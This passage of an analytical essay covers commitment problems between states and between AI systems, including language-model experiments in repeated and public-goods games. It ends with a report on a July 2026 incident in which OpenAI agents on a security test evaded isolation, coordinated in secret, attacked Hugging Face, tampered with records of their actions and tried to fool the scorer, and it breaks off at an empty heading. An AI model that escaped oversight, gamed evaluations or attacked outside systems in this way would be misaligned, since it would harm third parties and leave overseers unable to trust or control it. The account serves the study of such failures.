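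The Concert of Europe could help powers reach agreements and gave them some reason to expect restraint from each other, but it did not bind a power whose interests had changed.

The thirteen American states began with a similarly loose arrangement. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone, and states often failed to pay. The Constitution of 1787 gave a common government its own taxes, army and courts. It came into force once nine states had accepted it, so no state had to join alone. Rhode Island joined only in 1790, after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off its trade.

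A common government made promises between the states much easier to enforce, but it did not remove the conflict of interest over slavery. Eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. The seceding states could fight because they had kept their own governments, militias and territory. The founding bargain had also harmed people who had no say in it, by giving Southern states extra seats in Congress for three-fifths of the people they enslaved.

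The European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries created in 1951, pooled only two industries. France feared that a recovering West Germany would again grow strong enough to attack it, and coal and steel were what armies needed most. The members put both industries under a joint High Authority that could make binding decisions, instead of trying to keep Germany weak. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, said the aim was to make war between France and Germany "materially impossible". The plan addressed the problem of a disputed resource that makes its owner stronger, because steel under joint control was less useful for a secret build-up. Members of the community and of the European Union that grew out of it have never fought one another.

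Waltz's followers reply that the six members might have stayed at peace without the community, because American troops protected Western Europe and all six faced the Soviet Union. Countries choose how closely to unite, and those that unite closely are usually friendly already. This makes union look better at keeping peace than it is, the opposite of the bias in peacekeeping, where outsiders take on the hardest cases. It is therefore safer to conclude that pooled power can secure a peace the parties already want than that it can create one between enemies.

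### Whether a leading state could promise restraint

AI development is a current example of the commitment problem between states. Several American companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. Other governments may fear that such systems would give the United States a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. They might then attack before the United States gained that advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use it to threaten its rivals' survival. They accept that rivals could be wrong about the danger and that fear alone could start a war.

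In their model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. Suppose dominating the rival would be worth 10 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The rival would lose 8 if it were dominated, and each side would lose 2 in a preventive war now. Without reassurance, the rival attacks if it thinks the leader is more than 25 percent likely to be aggressive.

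The leader could try to prove its good intentions by spending a large sum that it will never get back. A restrained leader would pay up to 2, the amount it would lose in the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 12, because it would avoid the war and could also dominate its rival later. The rival learns nothing from the payment, since an aggressive leader would spend any sum that a restrained one would.

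A promise to hold back would be credible if breaking it would leave the leader worse off by at least 10. Governments usually rely on reputation to make their promises credible, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state with overwhelming power may not care what other states think. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. There is also a *type shift problem*, because the officials who made the promise may leave office, or may change their minds once domination becomes possible.

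One of their more promising ideas is for the leader to put assets where it would lose them if it broke its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked. But the stake might have to be enormous, because a sum that looks large today could be trivial to a country with powerful AI. An aggressive leader might also seize the chips by force.

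A still more speculative plan would make American equipment shut down automatically after an American first strike. As a partial precedent, Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used that mechanism in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result, so even an automatic penalty may depend on other states to carry it out.

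The United States could instead build AI systems that refuse to help dominate other countries, but developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable. Rivals would also have to verify the systems they know about and rule out secret ones. And every system would have to pass the restriction on to any successor it helped build. AI systems making promises to each other would face the same three difficulties.

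Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance would be very hard if rivals were certain that the United States was both about to gain the advantage and willing to abuse it. It is easier if rivals have realistic doubts. In the example, a rival that sees only an even chance of the leader ever gaining the advantage attacks only if it thinks the leader is more than 50 percent likely to be aggressive. Diplomacy, officials with a record of restraint and stronger congressional control over war could then be enough in combination, though not alone. The argument is theoretical, and no government has tried the stronger measures.

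### How AI systems differ from states

The obstacles to agreement between states carry over well to AI systems, because Fearon's model requires only parties that can hurt each other, hide information and break promises. States and AI systems may differ in how often each obstacle arises and which remedies are available.

**Number of parties.** If few companies can build the most capable systems, only a few systems may matter at first. Five systems form 10 pairs, while the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. Waltz thought a world with two great powers was more stable than one with several, because each has only one main rival to watch. Agreements should be easier to reach and monitor among a few parties, but there are also fewer outsiders to act as referees. Peacekeepers are useful partly because they come from countries that were not in the war.

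**Speed.** Diplomats in 1914 waited hours for telegrams. AI systems could exchange thousands of proposals in that time, but they could also attack much faster. The danger of a first strike depends on whether the victim can detect an attack and respond before it is over. If attack and response both speed up a thousandfold, the systems face the same danger as before, but people are worse off because governments lose the days they had to reconsider.

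A system with hidden backups could survive the destruction of its data centers and retaliate later. Nuclear submarines give states a similar ability, which makes a first strike less useful and therefore less tempting. But copying also undermines disarmament. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching workers cut it in half, but a deleted program may still exist on another disk.

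Weapons inspectors can count a state's warheads but cannot read its leader's intentions. If AI systems learned to read each other's weights, they could check each other's aims directly. This would help most where equipment has both peaceful and hostile uses, which is what made biological weapons so hard to control. Nobody can yet read a large network's goals reliably, so this advantage is only a possibility. If AI systems learned to do it before people did, they could trust each other on grounds that no human could check.

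**Ability to merge.** Members of a federation keep separate populations, territories and often armed forces, so they can try to leave. If two AI systems merged their utility functions in a joint successor, there might be no separate system left to secede. Of all the differences between states and AI systems, this one most favors lasting agreements, though a badly designed union would be as hard to leave as a good one.

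Power could shift between AI systems much faster than it does between states, which would make agreement harder. China took about five years to triple its nuclear arsenal, and that made a treaty between two other powers unacceptable to one of them. Werner's finding about renewed wars suggests that the effect of faster shifts could be large. AI systems could adjust their terms more often than states do, but this does not help if one side expects that the other will be unable to punish it after the next shift in power.

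**No home population.** War kills a state's own citizens, who can sometimes vote their leaders out or refuse to fight. An AI system has no such population unless its makers give it reason to care about one, so it may lose less by fighting, which would narrow the bargaining range. In the first power-station example, halving each side's losses would narrow the range from between 0.5 and 0.7 to between 0.55 and 0.65. Leaders can also make a promise more credible by risking punishment at home for breaking it, which an AI system could not do. But an AI system has no rival party to outbid and no ruling family to protect, so it may avoid wars that benefit a faction at the expense of the country. People near the data centers could still suffer heavily in a conflict, though the systems would not need their consent to start one.

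## Experiments with language models in games and simulated societies

Language models offer more direct evidence about AI systems than the record of human states does, because researchers can put thousands of pairs of models into the same dilemma and record every choice. In a typical experiment, a prompt explains the payoffs and lists the earlier moves, each model replies with its next move, and a program adds up the points. These models are much less capable than the systems the theory describes, so they are only a rough guide to what those systems would do. But the experiments can show whether remedies that work in theory also work with real software, and whether cooperation rises or falls as models improve.

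### Repeated games

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had three early OpenAI models play a large set of two-player games. GPT-4, the most advanced, did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it always defected after the other player had defected once, a strategy called grim trigger. It did worse in a game in which two players want to go out together but prefer different events. Players can easily solve this game by taking turns, but GPT-4 failed to follow a partner that alternated. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), coordination improved when the prompt had the model predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

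In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments like Axelrod's with language models among the players. In most of their seven tournaments, small models from OpenAI and Google played against ten classic strategies, and players that scored well became more common. The game was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, the match had a fixed chance of ending, which the models were told. Against a grim trigger player, who defects forever after the opponent's first defection, cooperating scores higher on average than defecting when that chance is 10 or 25 percent, but not when it is 75 percent.

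Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash roughly followed this calculation. It cooperated in 85 percent of its moves when the chance of ending was 10 percent, in 77 percent when it was 25 percent, and in only 2 percent when it was 75 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88, 87 and 96 percent of its moves at the same three probabilities. In the tournament with the shortest matches, no copies of GPT-4o mini remained by the third of five phases, and copies of Gemini made up 16 of the final 24 players.

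That victory is less decisive than it looks, because the tournament's rules amplified small differences in score when deciding which players would multiply. The two models averaged almost the same score per move, 2.21 for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini. Each of the main conditions also ran only once. In another tournament, these two models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played each other and two simple programs, and each match had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. All three models cooperated in more than 92 percent of their moves.

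*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 newer models from seven developers. In the main cooperation games, the prompt stated that there would be ten rounds. When players know which round is the last, the standard argument is that they should defect in every round. People follow this argument only partly, and 10 to 20 percent typically still cooperate at the end. The table gives the cooperation rates of three models that behaved very differently.

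| Model | Overall | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 played something close to tit for tat and usually kept cooperating even when nobody could punish it for defecting any more. Affonso suggests that it may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but concedes that it may just not reason backwards from the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 percent of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but always defected in the tenth.

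The overall cooperation rates are not strictly comparable, because the nine leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination, while GPT-5 Nano also played other language models. A model that plays nearly tit for tat cooperates about as often as its opponents do, so its overall rate depends on which opponents it faces. But the difference in opponents cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's rate, because it defected even against players that had just cooperated.

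Cooperation also changed sharply between model generations. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3. An agreement between two AI systems might therefore fail after a routine update to one of them.

A model's cooperation rate did not predict how much it demanded in bargaining. In games between models, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent of the prize. Two such demands would seldom add up to more than the whole prize, but most of these games have an obvious even split, which the power-station dispute lacks.

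### Games with added incentives to cooperate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four dilemmas, with instructions to maximize their own points. In one-round games, all the recent models defected nearly every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. The defectors included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cooperated about 70 percent of the time in Affonso's games. Those games had ten rounds, and the sample prompt Affonso published has no instruction to maximize the score. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

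In 2024, Piatti and colleagues used a simulation called GovSim to study how groups of language models shared a common resource. A 2026 study tested newer models on several dilemmas, including a related one called the *public goods game*, in which each player gains by leaving the contributions to others. When the game had only one round, the models still did not contribute unless something changed their incentives.

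Tewolde and colleagues then tried four ways of changing them:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see the new partner's record. In one version they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players may hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. The plan might be to cooperate for both players if both hand over, and to defect if only one does.
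- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what each does. In this study's Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator brings 3 and mutual cooperation brings 2. If a defector had to pay a cooperator 2, it would keep only 1, so both players would do better by cooperating.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that scored best.

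| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition between models therefore made cooperation rarer when no mechanism supported it and almost universal when one did. However, the most successful mechanisms relied on the experimenters' software to carry out every contract and mediator's plan. Rival AI systems would need some way to bind themselves to have the same assurance. Repeated play needs no enforcer, so its result is more relevant to systems with no authority above them.

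Contracts also let some models do better than others. The version of Gemini 3 Flash that did not reason before answering scored an average of 1.14, more than it would have scored if all players had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

Reputation worked poorly, even though in theory it can sustain cooperation as well as repetition can. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record yet, so a good reputation brought little benefit. More information about past partners made the results slightly worse. If more capable systems had the same weakness, identifiers and public records would do less to sustain agreements than they should in theory.

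Some models also cooperated about as often whether or not they would meet the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1 percent of their decisions with a fixed partner but in only 28.5 percent when partners changed. The language model Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions. When partners changed, Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent.

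A longer memory may make models less cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (2026) describes tests of seven models that could see up to 80 earlier rounds and knew that another round was 99 percent likely. It reports that seeing more rounds weakened their intent to cooperate. One possible reason is that a long record preserves old defections, so a model may keep retaliating after one with a shorter memory would have stopped. In theory, though, memory should also help cooperation, because a player cannot punish a defection it has forgotten.

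### Models that read each other's code

Models playing a repeated game can see only each other's past moves, but in a program game they can also read the code that decides each other's next move. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could understand and write programs for such games in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

The researchers first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. After the researchers removed comments and revealing names from the code, OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88 percent correct. When they replaced every name with a meaningless string, it still got 84 percent. Models made more mistakes about strategies that choose partly at random.

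This only partly tests what a program game requires. Tit for tat and a program that always cooperates both cooperate in every round with a constant cooperator, so the correct answer is the same for both. But a player deciding whether it could safely defect would need to know which one it was facing.

In the main experiment, agents built on Kimi K2, an openly available model, wrote a new program for each of ten successive matches, after seeing their opponent's previous program. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing. Some agents were told only to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the *Coin Game*, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their color.

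The deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses in their opponents' code more often than the others did. They were also the only ones that regularly wrote *feints*, code that seemed mainly meant to mislead the reader. One of them wrote a Coin Game program that simulated the opponent's likely reply to each possible move and picked the highest-scoring move. Yet deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to exploiters, partly because they often wrote defenses against what they had seen in the opponent's previous program.

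The programs relied on reading code less than the theory might suggest. They inspected the opponent's code much less after the first match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs similar to tit for tat, which respond to moves instead of code. Each match lasted ten rounds, so the ordinary incentives of repeated play may explain most of the cooperation. The experiment provides little evidence that language models would find the one-round cooperation that FairBot achieves.

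In a simulated population where successful agents became more common, agents that simply maximized their score took over the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. Both sides could read short Python programs in full, but this transparency did not guarantee that honest agents would win.

### Conventions that nobody planned

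Agents with no conflict of interest still need to settle on the same rule. Hammond and colleagues' simulated drivers failed to do this because each had learned a different rule beforehand. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; later published in *Science Advances*) found that agents without a prior rule can develop one.

In one experiment, researchers formed groups of 24 copies of one model and paired the copies at random. Each copy chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if its partner chose the same letter and losing 50 otherwise. The copies remembered only their last five encounters, and their prompts did not mention a wider group. Even so, every group came to use a single letter. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 copies also reached agreement.

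The outcome was often biased even when the individual agents were not. Given only the letters Q and M, a new agent built on Llama 3.1 picked each about half the time. After failing to match twice, first with M and then with Q, it chose M 85 percent of the time. After failing with Q and then M, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Asymmetries like this pushed groups towards M. A safety test that examined one agent at a time, before it had any history, would have missed the bias.

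A few stubborn agents could also overturn an established convention. The researchers added agents that always used the other letter and measured how many it took to make the rest of the group switch. The threshold ranged from 2 percent of the group (one agent in 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had been using. In similar experiments with people, it was about 25 percent. An agreement that rested only on habit could therefore be very fragile, and one hijacked system might be enough to change it.

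De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed even the reward for matching. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions. One at a time, agents saw everyone's current opinion and chose again. Let m be the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. In nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

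P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and β is the *majority force*, which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 30 agents out of 50 hold the first opinion, so that m is 0.2. If β is 0, the next agent chooses at random. If β is 1, it joins the majority 60 percent of the time, and if β is 3, it does so 77 percent of the time.

A lasting majority can form only if β is above 1. For the whole group to agree quickly, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models, β also fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold with 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

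De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the roughly 200 people who can form a stable informal group. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) explains the limits more simply, by how accurately a model reads a list of opinions, and attributes little to social ability. In its measurements, agents followed a three-quarters majority however long the list was, and had trouble only with narrow majorities in long lists.

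The journal version received wide attention in August 2026. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo's warning that individually well-aligned agents could settle into a harmful state through conformity alone. De Marzo also cautioned that the study had found only "a basic ingredient" of teamwork and did not prove that agents could cooperate on difficult projects. Because the agents had nothing to gain by disagreeing, the study tested coordination but not cooperation between rivals.

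### Playing against copies

Researchers have also tested Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, that players who reason alike should cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine models were told how similar their opponent was before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, switching to full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent.

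The switch happened near the 71 percent threshold that evidential decision theory gives for the usual payoffs, but this may be a coincidence, since a similarity score is not the probability of making the same choice. The GPT model in the study defected at every score, as causal decision theory recommends. The Claude model's cooperation rate rose to 70 percent at a similarity of 80 percent and then fell to zero, which fits neither theory. Cooperation based on similarity also became much harder with more than two players.

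In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had two models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, each model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which then grew by 60 percent and was split evenly. A model got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed, but if both contributed everything, each ended the round with 16 points instead of 10. Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and falsely told others that they were playing themselves.

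Models behaved differently when they were supposedly playing themselves, but the direction of the change depended on their instructions. When both players were told to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 fewer points per round against a supposed copy of itself. When both were told to maximize their own payoff, it contributed 3.0 more. Three other models showed the same pattern, though the size of the differences varied.

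Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models who the opponent was, and stopped asking them for reasons. With two selfish players, the increase shrank to 0.1 points for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, and became a decrease for Llama 4 and Qwen3. This suggests the large effects in the first study depended heavily on how the researchers presented the game.

Only their third study used real copies, in groups of four. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told this and instructed to favor the group. When the models were instructed to be selfish, being told had no significant effect on Sonnet 4's contributions, but Qwen3 contributed more and Llama 4 contributed less. Telling current models that they face copies of themselves can therefore change their behavior, but it does not reliably produce the cooperation that Hofstadter argued for.

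### Simulated crises

The Prisoner's Dilemma has only two moves, but real disputes usually allow many degrees of pressure. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put leading models into simulated nuclear crises with a ladder of 30 options. These range from stopping military activities and proposing a ceasefire to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. The steps between include, in ascending order, a full-scale conventional assault, a nuclear test as a demonstration and a tactical nuclear strike.

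The seven scenarios differ in how much each side has at stake and in whether there is a deadline, which can be 12 to 20 turns away. These differences matter for the theory of agreement. A side can answer a small escalation with another small one, which is closer to tit for tat than an all-out attack is. A deadline may work like the known last round of a repeated game. Payne calls the models' reasoning sophisticated, but a model can use sophisticated reasoning to coerce as well as to show restraint.

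### What such games can show

The results depend heavily on instructions. Long and Teplica reversed some effects with a few changes to their prompts, and an instruction to maximize points may explain part of the difference between Affonso's results and those of Tewolde and colleagues. Affonso planned to test other cover stories and goals but did not do so at scale. A cooperation rate from one of these experiments therefore describes a model's behavior under a particular prompt, not a fixed trait. Owners write the instructions for AI systems in use, and two owners in a dispute may well tell their systems to win.

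Language models' training data also includes a lot of writing about these games. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suspect that its frequent appearance in the data may be one reason. Researchers have tried to reduce the influence of this writing. Affonso labeled the moves with neutral letters, and Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that uncertain endings and unfamiliar opponents leave little for a model to copy. But a model could still recognize the game and apply general advice about it, which would not help in a dispute that nobody had written about.

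A model may also recognize that it is in an experiment. In 35 of the roughly 18,000 rounds in Long and Teplica's first study, Claude Sonnet 4 referred to a human, sometimes saying that the human had repeated the rules and might want it to reconsider its strategy. A model that notices it is being tested could behave better than it would elsewhere.

The stakes in these games were also tiny. A model that gives up 2 points by cooperating loses nothing it can use later, whereas a system that gave up a power station might never get it back. No player could disable its opponent, copy itself or hide a second data center. The games could therefore be a poor guide to how systems would behave when a defection would be decisive.

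It is still unclear whether more capable models cooperate more. In Affonso's experiments, Anthropic's leading models cooperated in about 70 percent of moves and its cheaper Haiku models in about 40 percent, but the two groups faced different opponents. Tewolde and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because all their models faced the same mixture of opponents. The older GPT-4o cooperated most in single rounds, where others could exploit it, but earned only 0.24 with mediators, while the Claude and Gemini models earned about 0.86. The newer models seem better at working out which choices earn more, which can lead them to cooperate under one set of rules and defect under another.

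It would be good news if rival systems could build arrangements that kept cooperation in each system's interest until the end. Without such arrangements, a system might behave as Gemini 3 Pro did. It cooperated in most early rounds, then stopped when its partners could no longer respond.

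## The unsanctioned cooperation of OpenAI agents in July 2026

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent gets a piece of software with a known security flaw and has to prove that it can exploit the flaw. The company intended each agent to work alone and tried to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. By July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents got around their isolation, broke into outside systems and tampered with some of the records of their own actions.

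Most of the public evidence on how the agents organized comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, with access to the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, agreed with them on seven questions to answer, and could remove non-public information from what they published.

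The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several mistakes in the model's work, expect that others remain, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The message counts are fairly reliable because they come directly from the board. Claims about why the agents in the attack acted as they did are less reliable, since they depend largely on one AI system's interpretation of another's reasoning.

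### From a request for help to a division of labor

Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent stuck on an impossible task started the main board on the evening of July 8 by asking for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

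The agents soon had a way to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have passed immediately. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the scorer there.

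About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active, though its share fell from roughly 20 percent on July 9 to 5 percent on July 11. The agents it assigned often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it.

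The figures suggest that the agents' organization was looser than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About nine-tenths of assignments came from other agents, and many agents needed no orders. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. In an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, but only 25 had an assignment or division of labor among their motives.

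The agents also made rules for shared work. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file, call a HOLD on changes to it, or VETO another agent's plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. The teammate checked how long the team had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent proposed a riskier step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, too little time for anyone to answer. Agents also complained that others had overwritten their work or ignored their holds.

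New conventions did not always spread. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox never received a message in it. Another agent apparently invented mailboxes independently about five hours later, and this time other agents adopted the idea. For more than four days, any agent could post under any other's name. On July 13, after one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another, some agents began using digital signatures, which show that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents adopted them that day and sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it. Agents that later found the board learned the practice from these messages.

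In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. In a swarm, each member reacts to its neighbors, as birds do in a flock. A tribe has shared norms, expects sacrifices from its members and keeps institutions that outlast them. The vetoes, assignments and handover fit this description well. Morris compares the process to a much faster version of human cultural evolution. But language models learn from text that includes detailed descriptions of human teams, so the agents may have been applying familiar practices more than inventing new ones.

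It is also unclear how well the organization worked. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. Early on July 12, a large share of them stopped running at once, probably because something external shut them down. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then. Activity fell sharply, but because so many other agents had also stopped, the drop does not show how much the group depended on its coordinators.

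### Agents that risked their own tasks

Most of this coordination involved no real conflict of interest. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran the same unreleased research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for nearly all the rest. Their goals also aligned, since a general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, and one agent passing would not have stopped another from passing. Agents had some incentive to leave the shared work to others, but an agent that could not solve its own task had little else to do. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding and found only a few explicit trades.

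Some agents made sacrifices. Certain experiments could crash the agent that ran them, or produced a result only after its run had ended. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing time left to run these experiments. They also pressed agents that believed they would be disqualified because they had already seen the answer to their own task. One volunteer agreed to a risky test, announced it and was not heard from again. Within minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

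Another agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. A second agent told the first that it had nothing to lose, that the result could save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its word. The first agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away the rest of its run, but that fairness and the total benefit favored going ahead. It seems to have decided to do so, though the investigators could not confirm that it did.

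By contrast, the agent that had first proposed one of these lines of research cancelled its experiment. Shortly before submitting its own answer, it had estimated that the experiment had less than a 5 percent chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20 percent chance of ruining its task.

Both decisions could come from a mild concern for others. Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by 1 percentage point for each of 300 other agents, or 3 extra passes on average. An agent with a 2 percent chance of passing would give up 0.02 of a pass by volunteering, so it should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than about 0.7 percent of its own. For an agent with a 50 percent chance, the threshold would be about 17 percent. An agent that thinks it has already failed therefore needs very little altruism to volunteer. A purely selfish agent would not volunteer, because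 it would not take even a small risk for a result it could never use.

Repeated play cannot explain these sacrifices either. An agent about to end its own run is in a known last round, because the others cannot reward it for going ahead or punish it for refusing.

### Agents that held back

A few agents refused to take part in some or all of the attack. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but did not, although it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and it obeyed when another agent vetoed this as a way of manipulating a person. Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical doubts rarely limited what the agents did, even though many recognized that the attack was outside their task.

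No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job or saw no easy way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

The participants were not a random sample of OpenAI's agents. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Many of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never posted there. The rate of more than 90 percent therefore describes agents that had already joined the group, and is weak evidence of how many would have joined if all of them had been invited.

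### Competing explanations

OpenAI attributes the cooperation to training. It trains its leading models to work with other agents through an official messaging tool. In rare cases, when this tool was switched off during training, agents improvised other channels, and training rewarded them for it. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. This explanation is the best supported because it is based on records from before the attack. It also fits an observation by Wijk and colleagues that agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions.

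Most of the agents ran the same model, so they could also have cooperated through superrationality, the idea that players who reason alike should expect to make the same choice. The passages that Wijk and colleagues quote offer little support for this, because in them the agents mention fairness, peers and the benefit to the group but do not argue that a copy would decide the same way. However, the reasons a model writes down may not be what caused its behavior.

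*Liquid intelligence*, an online essay, proposes that the agents had only a weak sense of being separate from one another. Developers train a model, not a particular agent, so an agent may treat text from another agent as part of its own work. The essay presents this as unproven, and the transcripts are evidence against a strong version of it, because agents haggled over who should take risks, weighed their own chances separately from those of others, and worried about impersonation. The essay also reports a small experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol was barely more willing to cooperate with copies of itself than a much older model was. This is only weak evidence against the training explanation, because Sol ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack.

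Anderson emphasizes peer influence. Some agents justified continuing by saying that others were already doing it. If one copy of a model accepts this reason, other copies in the same situation probably will too, and many can go wrong at once. This would explain how the attack spread so quickly after the first success.

### An outlier or a warning

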